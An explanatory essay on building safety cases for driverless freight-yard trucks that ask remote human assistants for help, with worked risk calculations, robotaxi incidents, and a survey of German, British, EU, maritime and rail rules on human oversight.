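To show that a freight yard is safe, its operator needs more than a well-measured error rate for remote assistants. The operator also has to explain what a truck does before it asks for help, what happens if nobody replies, and what protects the forklift driver if the reply is wrong. Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, a method that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, their paper, stresses that engineers should start the case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired.

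### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck stops within 4 metres of losing its radio link". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as the log of 300 tests in which engineers cut the link. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. In this example, it would have to explain why the results of 300 stops on a dry test track apply to a wet yard.

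A safety case can easily leave out the argument, the reasoning that connects the evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI systems that lacks this reasoning.

A defeater is a reason why a claim may be false or why the evidence may not support it. For example, "The brakes wear out within a year" is a reason why the claim about the 4 metres may be false, while "The engineers cut the link only at low speed" only weakens the evidence for it. For each defeater, the developer can produce more evidence, change the design, or record the remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable.

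### A case for one yard

The top claim for the invented yard might be that "at up to 15 km/h, in this fenced yard, with the current software and staffing, the driverless trucks pose no greater risk of death or serious injury than the human-driven trucks they replace." Without a comparison or a number, the developer could define "acceptable risk" however it wanted. UL Standards & Engagement describes a US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would set a similar test for automated trucks in interstate commerce.

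Much of the case, such as the claims about brakes and tyres, does not concern the remote assistant. The part that does has five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence that would support it | One defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The truck recognises when it needs help | Fault injection: engineers cover a camera, delete objects from the sensor data and place unfamiliar loads in the lane | The truck mistakes overhanging steel bars for empty space and never asks |
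| It reaches a safe stop without help | Engineers cut the link, a sensor or the main computer at random moments | The truck stops across the fire lane |
| It asks an answerable question | Simulator trials in which the yard's own assistants answer questions about recorded scenes | The answer depends on something outside the picture |
| It gets a competent answer in time | Network tests at busy hours, response logs, and test questions with known answers | A power cut makes every truck ask at once, as in San Francisco |
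| It rejects dangerous answers | Engineers send wrong answers on purpose and count the refusals | The truck's sensors can't detect the danger either |

The claim about recognition is the hardest to support, because the log has no record of queries a truck should have sent but didn't. Fault injection covers only the faults somebody thought of, so reviewers also need to sample uneventful trips and look for missed queries. If they check 600 partly blocked lanes and find none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that passes 200 partly blocked lanes a day would miss an average of one query a day.

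Incidents on public roads provide many defeaters for the safe stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented cases in which robotaxis caused trouble by stopping. About ten stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Because the cases come from news reports and public records, they can't show how often stops go wrong, but a safety engineer can ask whether each one could happen in the yard.

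Moving again after a stop can be more dangerous than staying stopped. The same collection includes a case from San Francisco in October 2023, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her too. The robotaxi stopped, but it misclassified the collision and tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her along the street. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence for any fallback manoeuvre that moves a vehicle out of the way.

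Human help can also take a truck somewhere it can't stop safely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that can't get through roadworks by itself. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection fails halfway through. The operator can no longer control the vehicle, and its own software is outside the conditions it was designed for, so nobody knows what it will do. The manufacturer can't guarantee a reliable connection because it doesn't control the mobile network.

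Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle should accept remote operation only where it can automatically move to a safe stop, which is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. They would use a dedicated system for this manoeuvre, whereas the standard ISO 23793-1 makes it a function of the ordinary driving software. A separate system is better when the ordinary software can't cope. But it needs its own view of the surroundings, since the team's earlier simulations suggested that just braking in a straight line can be unsafe when another vehicle follows. The paper gives a worked example but reports no road tests.

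In the yard, this means that no answer may send a truck to a place where it couldn't stop safely by itself. Suppose a truck passes the pallet at 10 km/h, takes half a second to detect that the link has failed, and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 1.4 metres during the delay and 1.9 metres while braking, so it needs at least 3.3 metres of clear ground ahead throughout the bypass. Shi and colleagues also mention limiting a vehicle's speed according to how close surrounding objects are, which would shorten that distance in a tight gap.

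The yard can check whether errors come from the questions or the assistants by showing its best assistants 200 recorded scenes with no time limit. If they still get 12 wrong, about 6% of such questions can't be answered from the picture provided. More training won't fix that, so the truck needs another camera angle or a clearer question.

Showing that a remote assistant is competent takes different evidence from showing that they answer in time. Measured competence depends on when in a shift the yard tests it. Aurora assigns its remote assistants to 12-hour day or night shifts, according to Interiano, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies have measures against fatigue, but one-hour trials would provide little evidence of how an assistant performs in the eleventh hour of a night shift. A late answer can be worse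 than none if the truck still acts on it. May Mobility's system does not carry out expired commands, a simple protection that is easy to test.

The truck's ability to reject dangerous answers looks best in tests that are too easy. Say it rejects 95% of dangerous answers when its sensors can detect the danger and 20% when they can't. The truck mostly asks about things it can't make out, so perhaps 70% of the dangerous answers it receives in real work are of the harder kind. It would then reject

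0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20% = 42.5%

of them. Engineers who test only with a dummy standing in plain view would report 95%. The Waymo car in Austin accepted a dangerous answer to a question of the harder kind.

### Why "a trained operator will intervene" is not evidence

If a developer supports the fourth subclaim by stating that "a trained operator will intervene", that prediction also needs evidence. A training certificate is evidence that the operator completed a course, but not that they will intervene.

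Gaube and colleagues write that people can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. For the yard, the sentence breaks down into smaller claims that engineers can test:

- The danger appears on the assistant's screen.
- The assistant recognises it.
- The assistant has a command that would stop the truck.
- The command takes effect before the truck reaches anyone.

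If any of these is false, the operator won't prevent the accident, however good the training. The one about the screen is often false for remote assistants. Tesla's assistants, for example, can connect to a vehicle only when the company's software assigns them a request, according to Tesla's letter to Markey. So they can't intervene in a danger that neither the vehicle nor a passenger has reported.

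The companies' letters describe how they train operators. Motional's programme takes about 60 days, and May Mobility's trainees have to pass simulations before they help real vehicles under supervision. Training makes operators more likely to be competent but doesn't measure whether they are. Motional says it evaluates agents partly on whether they complete requests and how long they take, but an agent who quickly sends a vehicle into danger would do well on both measures. At Tesla, experienced staff review randomly chosen requests to check whether the operator took the correct action. Such reviews could produce the wrong-answer rate that a safety case needs, though Tesla's letter gives no results.

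### Does safety depend on the person, or only service?

If a truck stays safe whatever its human assistant does, the assistant affects only its service, such as whether trailers arrive on time. But if a missing or wrong answer from the assistant can lead to an injury, safety depends on that person too, and the developer needs much stronger evidence about them.

Aurora's rule that a truck must stay safe when nobody replies is meant to ensure that only service, not safety, depends on the assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues instead that vehicles that stop when they lose contact with their assistants evidently rely on them in dangerous or uncertain situations. Aurora's position is stronger here, because a vehicle can need help to continue without needing help to avoid a crash. But the office is right that the companies assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance,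 and the second subclaim has to establish that it can.

A wrong answer is a separate test, and a vehicle can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the yard's 20 trucks each ask eight questions a day, or 58,400 a year in total. In 1% of cases, or 584 a year, the route in question is dangerous. Assistants miss the danger in 2% of those cases. With r as the share of dangerous answers that the truck rejects,

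dangerous moves per year = 584 × 0.02 × (1 − r)

The table compares this assistant with the worst possible one, who approves every dangerous route.

| Dangerous answers the truck rejects | Assistant misses 2% of dangers | Assistant misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | 6.7 a year | 336 a year |
| 95% | 0.6 a year | 29 a year |
| 99.9% | 0.01 a year | 0.6 a year |

If the truck rejected 95% of dangerous answers, the yard would have about 0.6 dangerous moves a year (one every 20 months) with good assistants and more than two a month with the worst one. The yard's safety therefore depends on the assistants, even if the company calls their answers advice. To achieve 0.6 a year without relying on the assistants at all, the truck would have to reject 99.9% of dangerous answers.

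The yard could get closer to that by limiting what the truck does in response to an answer. After "bypass from left", the truck might move only at walking pace and only where its safety scanner covers the whole route, stopping for anything the scanner detects. A mistaken answer would then usually lead to a second stop. The truck would refuse some safe bypasses, and a yard worker would have to walk over and clear the lane. That seems acceptable for a few blocked lanes a day. It would be a much greater burden for a robotaxi company with thousands of cars, which may be why such companies prefer to trust the answer.

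A service problem can also become a safety problem. A truck that waits by the fence for an hour is a nuisance, but if it waits in the fire lane, it endangers people in the warehouse. The developer can deal with this by marking areas where trucks may not stop and letting a truck enter one only when it detects a clear way out.

### What the standards require

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for safety cases about self-driving vehicles. Its third edition added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in March 2023 (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*). The ANSI standards store lists this edition as the most recent. The standard sets out topics that a safety case must cover. UL explains that these topics reflect how traditional practice must change for autonomy, for example to account for the absence of an operator who could respond to a fault.

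The published scope of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision and that no one is expected to intervene in normal operation. It also covers what people contribute outside normal operation, such as maintenance, and the vehicle's encounters with other people. If a truck requests help eight times a day and its safety depends on the replies, it is hard to fit within this scope, because the requests are part of normal operation. A developer using UL 4600 therefore has good reason to design for service dependence, where the truck may need the replies to keep working but not to stay safe.

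Developers who follow SACE, the University of York's 2022 guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, have to define the context in which a system will operate and then argue separately that it stays safe when it leaves that context. For the yard truck, this second argument covers situations the truck can't handle. The developer should use it to justify both the safe stop and whatever part the assistant plays afterward. A companion guide, AMLAS, covers machine-learned components, such as the software that detects pallets.

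ISO 21448, whose first full edition appeared in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in a road vehicle has broken, either because its design has limits or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. An assistant who has approved 500 harmless bypasses may approve the next one without looking, which is a foreseeable problem of this kind. Brettin and colleagues note that the standard's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't specify who or what brings the vehicle there, so the developer has to specify it.

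BSI Flex 1886, a British document on remotely operated vehicles, deals with remote staff more directly than these three, none of which is mainly about them. According to Brettin and colleagues, it calls for enough self-driving ability on board for the vehicle to stop safely when the link fails, and says that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. A companion document, BSI Flex 1887, covers the remote operator.

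A safety case has to argue how the evidence contributes to safety, so collecting all the documents the standards require isn't enough. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) makes this point about developers of automated driving.

### What companies have published

The most substantial outside reviews so far are TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo's safety case programme and remote assistance, which Waymo (2025) announced. For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims and finding evidence, and interviewed employees to check that they followed those policies. They assessed the programme against ISO 15026-2 and a guideline from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. For remote assistance, they spent several days on site and compared Waymo's practices with another AVSC guideline.

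*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) divides a vehicle's safety case into arguments about the product, the process that developed it, its conformance to standards and laws, its context, and the soundness of the reasoning. TÜV SÜD's audit findings mostly concern process and conformance rather than the product. The Austin car passed the school bus about two months after Waymo announced the audits, but that doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, because a well-run programme can still produce wrong answers.

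Interiano writes that Aurora, as a member of AVSC, "led the charge" to create clear definitions for remote assistance, and that its own operation conforms to the resulting guideline. Industry engineers know the work best, but they are unlikely to write a rule that requires their employers to publish error rates.

Outsiders also can't use the letters to Markey to compare the companies on the outcome that matters most, crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Markey asked for every recorded case. Motional answered that it had none. Aurora replied that its assistants don't operate the trucks, but didn't say whether any such event had occurred. May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla didn't address the question.

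Even a full claim of conformance may never become public. Under UL 4600, a company audits itself and an independent assessor reviews the result, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Phil Koopman, who helped to write the standard, told the magazine that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessor may be an employee, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm.

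### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes a particular truck, staff and yard, and all three change. The yard therefore needs indicators that show when a subclaim may no longer hold. The triggers below are examples.

| Indicator | Subclaim it checks | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to test questions | Competent answer | 9 or more in 400 |
| Slowest 1% of response times | Answer in time | More than 2 minutes |
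| Unrequested stops per 100 hours | Recognition and safe stop | A rise or fall of a third |
| Dangerous answers the truck accepts | Rejection | A single case |

The trigger of 9 wrong answers in 400 test questions is a compromise between false alarms and missed or late detection. If the developer assumed an error rate of 1%, the yard would expect 4 wrong answers in 400, and chance alone would produce 9 or more only about 2% of the time. If the rate had risen to 3%, the yard would reach the trigger about 85% of the time. At 100 questions a week, the full test takes four weeks, so a sudden drop in quality could do harm before anyone noticed it.

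Averages hide slow responses. If 990 requests get an answer in 10 seconds and the other ten wait 15 minutes while their trucks block lanes, the average is still only 19 seconds.

An unrequested stop is one that no person ordered and no scheduled task required. A rise in these stops may mean that a sensor is dirty or that new software produces low-confidence results more often. A sudden fall may mean that the system has improved, or that the truck no longer detects situations that used to make it stop. Reviewers can tell which by replaying old stops through the new software.

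Some changes should reopen the safety case before any indicator moves. A new software release can change which scenes reach the assistants, so it affects all five subclaims. Longer shifts, a new office or an influx of recruits affects competence and timing. Expanding the fleet from 20 to 40 trucks invalidates the evidence on response times, even if the trucks themselves are unchanged. Brettin and colleagues describe a framework for remotely driven vehicles in which any change in an approved region puts the vehicles in a minimal risk state until someone has evaluated the change. That rule is about right for a new loading dock, though too strict for a repainted line.

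### The charge of confirmation bias

Critics object that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for about 30 years. They missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

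Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what a company already believes. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for advanced AI, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case comes from identifying hazards and reducing them throughout development. Developers who write a case just before launch can only report that the tests found nothing wrong.

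Independent review is the usual remedy, but it failed with the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ hadn't read the reports it was supposed to check. An outside reviewer needs enough time, access to the raw logs and the authority to withhold approval, all of which a reviewer employed by the developer may lack.

Explicit defeaters make it harder to approve a case without reading it, because each needs a recorded answer. Haddon-Cave wanted to go further and replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would start from the dangers. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. A list of defeaters offers some of the same benefit, provided people other than the authors help write it. In the yard, the forklift drivers would be a good choice, because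 they know where trucks stop badly and have the most to lose if the developer is wrong.

The list of defeaters can still become a formality if the authors fill it with objections they have already answered. A reviewer can check by counting how many defeaters led to a design change, a lower speed limit or a withdrawn claim. If none of 50 did, the authors probably chose easy ones.

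## Where the law requires a person and where people have been removed

German law requires a natural person who can switch off a driverless vehicle on a public road, so a truck's operator would need a human supervisor even if a safety case showed that the truck was safe without its remote assistant. British law lets a company fill the equivalent role. The new UN rules do not yet cover remote assistance.

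| Rule | Who has to be there | What they must be able to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | A natural person, on site or remote | Switch the automation off; approve manoeuvres | In force since 2021 |
| UK, vehicle with a user-in-charge | Someone in the vehicle | Take control when the vehicle demands it | Passed in 2024; main scheme planned for late 2027 |
| UK, vehicle without one | A licensed operator, which can be a company | Oversee the vehicle | As above |
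| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Natural persons | Understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| International code for autonomous ships | A human master, aboard or ashore | Intervene when necessary | Voluntary since July 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Remote assistance not yet addressed | – | Adopted in June 2026; countries can object until early 2027 |
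| US federal rules | No specific duty for remote staff | – | Voluntary guidance under revision |

### Germany and Britain

German law calls the person who supervises a driverless vehicle the Technical Supervision. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the vehicle must drive without constant monitoring and only in an area that the authorities have approved. When it reaches a limit, it stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. It also stops if the radio link fails.

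German law gives the supervisor more power to stop the vehicle than to move it. The vehicle must switch off when the supervisor or someone on board orders it to, but it must check every manoeuvre the supervisor orders and reject any that would endanger people. The law thus requires the machine veto that American companies describe as a design choice.

A supervisor who negligently fails in these duties can be liable if someone gets hurt. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for harm even when it is not at fault. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the law places most duties on the keeper and that a private owner could hardly fulfil them.

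To pass the self-driving test in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The act does not count a vehicle as autonomous if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs an alert monitor therefore fails the test, so its manufacturer can't use the monitor to make up for weak software. This is a good rule because people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails.

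The act instead places responsibility on organisations. Every authorised vehicle needs a self-driving entity that is responsible for how it drives, and a vehicle travelling without a responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator to oversee it, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight becomes an offence. The vehicles have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Few of these provisions had practical effect by late 2026. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full act in the second half of 2027.

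### Article 14 and its limits

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

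These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems such as road traffic management software, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI that falls under the EU's approval laws for cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. The European Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a provider could supply all the required controls without knowing whether people use them in time.

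### A master for every ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships that run some functions autonomously or by remote control. In every mode of operation, a human master is responsible for the ship and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is.

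The code sets unusually specific requirements for making intervention possible. The override must be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. Crew and remote operators need ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they take responsibility. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and each location must show which one is in control. The navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's prior approval.

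Ships often allow that ample time. If two ships approach head-on at 12 knots each and detect each other 6 nautical miles apart, they have 15 minutes before they meet. A remote master could study the situation, ask a colleague and still turn early. In a crowded harbour, the same master might have less than a minute.

It is less clear how many ships one master may command. A 2025 paper on the draft code, published by the Council of the European Union, cites an IMO working group that had raised the possibility of one master for several vessels. The adopted code allows each ship only one master at a time, but its chapter on manning does not limit the number of ships per master. The code advises that adding a second ship to a control centre approved for one may require a review of the approval, which is sensible because two ships can need help at the same time.

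None of this is compulsory yet. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives July 2030 as the latest expected date for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force in January 2032.

### What the UN and US rules leave open

UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, relies more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This lets a manufacturer argue for or against a human role. But the original version does not address remote assistance, among other subjects, according to a working list that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. A guidance document, listed for a UN meeting in November 2026, is meant to explain the requirements without adding new ones.

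In the United States, binding duties come mainly from states, such as California's requirement to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Federal guidance is voluntary. On July 31, 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on updating it, with possible chapters on emergency responders and safety management. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the comment period runs for a year and may be extended.

### How metros removed the driver

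Metros have gone further than any of these vehicles in removing people. Lille in France opened an unattended line in 1983, and by 2018 the public transport association UITP counted more than 1,000 kilometres of such lines in 42 cities. These railways changed the track so that it rarely contains anything unexpected, which meant they did not need a computer that sees as well as a driver.

| What a driver does | What replaces it on an unattended line |
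|---|---|
| Watches for people on the track | Platform doors, fences and tunnels, or sensors that scan the track |
| Controls speed and distance from other trains | Automatic train control |
| Checks the doors before leaving | Sensors in the train doors and platform doors |
| Deals with faults | Control centre staff restart equipment; roving staff can drive by hand |
| Helps and evacuates passengers | Announcements and cameras, then staff who travel to the train |

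Platform doors can prevent deaths that a driver could not. A train that enters a station at 60 km/h and brakes at 1.3 m/s² needs more than 100 metres to stop, so even an attentive driver can't save someone who falls 50 metres ahead. Yong Woong Chung and colleagues estimated in 2016 that platform doors in Seoul had reduced suicides at stations by 89%. Paris installed platform doors on its busy Line 1 before it introduced driverless trains there in 2011. Nuremberg runs unattended trains with track sensors instead of platform doors.

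The doors can also trap passengers, though this is a smaller hazard. In January 2022, an elderly passenger died after getting caught at a platform door on Shanghai's driverless Line 15, while a staff member was trying to help her.

Many people still work on these lines. Control centre staff supervise the traffic, technicians maintain the equipment, and in Copenhagen stewards travel the network to check tickets, help passengers and respond to emergencies. On July 21, 2014, an electrician's mistake cut power to the control systems of Vancouver's SkyTrain and stopped trains for hours. Some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. When trains have no driver, help has to come from elsewhere, and a network-wide failure can strand many trains at once.

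Metros are therefore good evidence that a railway can do without a driver, but weak evidence that a robotaxi can do without remote assistance, because a city can't put platform doors along every street. A freight yard is in between, because its owner can fence it, separate the forklifts from the trucks and decide who comes in.

### One pilot in cruise

Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a long trip, so the second pilot can seem unnecessary during cruise. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls during cruise while the other rests, and both would be on duty for take-off and landing. Airlines could then operate some long flights with fewer pilots than today.

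EASA commissioned a study of this idea from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots at work, because the pilot at the controls might fall ill or doze off unnoticed, would have no colleague to cross-check decisions, and would need toilet breaks. The resting pilot might also wake up too drowsy to help.

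A rule of thumb in aviation medicine shows how much safety depends on the second pilot. It accepts a pilot whose risk of sudden incapacitation is 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. Roughly a tenth of flight time is critical, and the rule assumes that the other pilot fails to take over safely in one of 100 such cases:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour

If the other pilot is asleep, the final factor depends on a system that detects the incapacitation and wakes them. A late alarm during cruise often does no harm, because the autopilot can keep the aircraft flying, but it matters if something else fails in the meantime. Air France 447 hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, and drowsiness after waking can last much longer than that.

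The study concerns today's cockpits, so it does not show that airliners will always need two pilots at work. EASA has since turned to research on "smart" cockpits, which could first make two-pilot flights safer. If research shows that this equipment can detect an ill pilot and catch the errors a colleague would catch, the case for reduced crews will be stronger.

### A factory that runs in the dark

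A 2003 article in the magazine Business 2.0 reported that the Japanese robot maker FANUC had run part of its production without staff since 2001, for up to 30 days at a time. The claim is old and comes largely from the company, and there is no published record of faults or injuries. It is plausible, though, because the parts arrive in known positions, nobody is there to get hurt, and a jammed machine can wait for a technician. The 30-day limit implies that people come back, and they still plan, supply and repair the factory.

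### Is a person needed forever?

The usual argument for permanence has three premises:

1. Open environments keep producing cases that designers did not foresee.
2. Some of those cases need human judgement or physical help.
3. Someone must answer for the outcome.

Therefore, the argument goes, an automated system in an open environment will always need a person.

The record so far supports the first premise. Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights but not for the number of requests they would send in a large blackout. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to come true. But a machine may safely handle a case its designers never imagined, often just by stopping. The premise supports a human role only if stopping is dangerous or somebody has to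 get the machine moving again.

Growth can also keep people employed while each machine needs them less. If a fleet expands from 3,000 vehicles to 300,000 while requests for help per vehicle fall to a twentieth, the company has to answer five times as many requests as before. A larger control room therefore doesn't show that people will be needed permanently.

The second premise combines a need for human judgement with a need for physical help, and the need for judgement may end much sooner. Waymo says its software already settles most requests by itself, and an automated remote operator may one day answer the rest. Nobody has shown that machines will remain unable to handle some class of traffic situation. The need for physical help looks more durable, because a passenger may collapse or a trailer may lose a wheel. That is a reason to keep people who can reach the vehicle, but it doesn't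 require anyone to supervise its driving.

A person can also do harm by intervening, as a dispatcher does by rejecting good advice. Let p be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the person corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the person spoils. The person reduces the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

If a person corrects 80% of the machine's errors (c = 80%) and wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions (f = 1%), the person reduces the total number of errors only when the machine is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, then in 10,000 decisions the person corrects 8 errors and adds about 100.

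But some errors do more harm than others. If the person can only stop the machine, most of those 100 mistakes are short delays. If an uncorrected machine error does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the person is still worth having until the machine's error rate falls below about one in 8,000. This is a strong argument for the German arrangement, in which the vehicle always stops when instructed but checks an instruction to move. It also means that people should keep the power to stop a machine for longer than the power to direct it.

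The third premise is right, but it doesn't mean a live operator is needed. No one is kept on a metro train to take the blame for it, and the British act makes a company responsible for how a car drives. A company can't feel guilt or go to prison, as critics may point out, but it can lose its business. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work. None of this required a remote operator to blame. Some people will still want, on principle, a human to make decisions that could kill someone. That position is coherent, but its supporters have to accept any extra accidents it causes.

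### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in the system can make it harder to find out who is responsible for a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

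One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. It appeared closed on the control panel because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators. Elish also discusses the pilots of Air France 447.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. She bore real responsibility because she had a working brake and had not been watching the road. But the criminal case did not address Uber's choices about staffing, emergency braking and supervision.

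The laws on Level 3 cars differ in how well they protect the person behind the wheel. In Germany, someone who activates the automation still counts as the driver, according to Haufe's edition of the Road Traffic Act. After an accident, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The car must store when the system was active and when it requested a takeover, which helps the driver do this.

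Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives more protection. A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. This protection can continue after the person takes over, if the car caused the problem beforehand and the person then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. A driver who gets control two seconds before the car runs a red light would therefore have a good defence. There are exceptions, and the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters other than the driving.

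The code for autonomous ships is riskier. The trade publication gCaptain praises it for settling who is in command when nobody is on the bridge. The code also gives the master ample time, information and an independent override, which comes close to meeting the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. But under one clause, crew and remote operators are expected to be "always" able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nothing in the research on takeovers suggests that people can meet that standard. If a court applied it to a master ashore who had been watching three ships for ten hours without incident, the master would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little ability to prevent.

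### Making oversight more than a name on a form

Some proposals try to fix the person's job, and others question whether the job should exist. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) mostly do the first. They argue that people have meaningful control over a system if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, such as a designer or manager, who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A yard could meet the tracing condition with an engineer who sets the trucks' speed limit and knows what happens if it is too high, but not with a monitor who can't stop a truck in time.

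Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He finds that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier to introduce faulty systems. He argues that organisations shouldn't adopt an algorithm until they have shown that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. His subject is public administration, but the reasoning applies well to a control room or a truck yard, where the effect of oversight is easier to measure.

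A company could record its test results in its safety case before launch, including how much time people had to act. After an accident, investigators could compare that record with what happened. If the operator had 2 seconds and the tests had allowed 10, the company would have to explain the difference.
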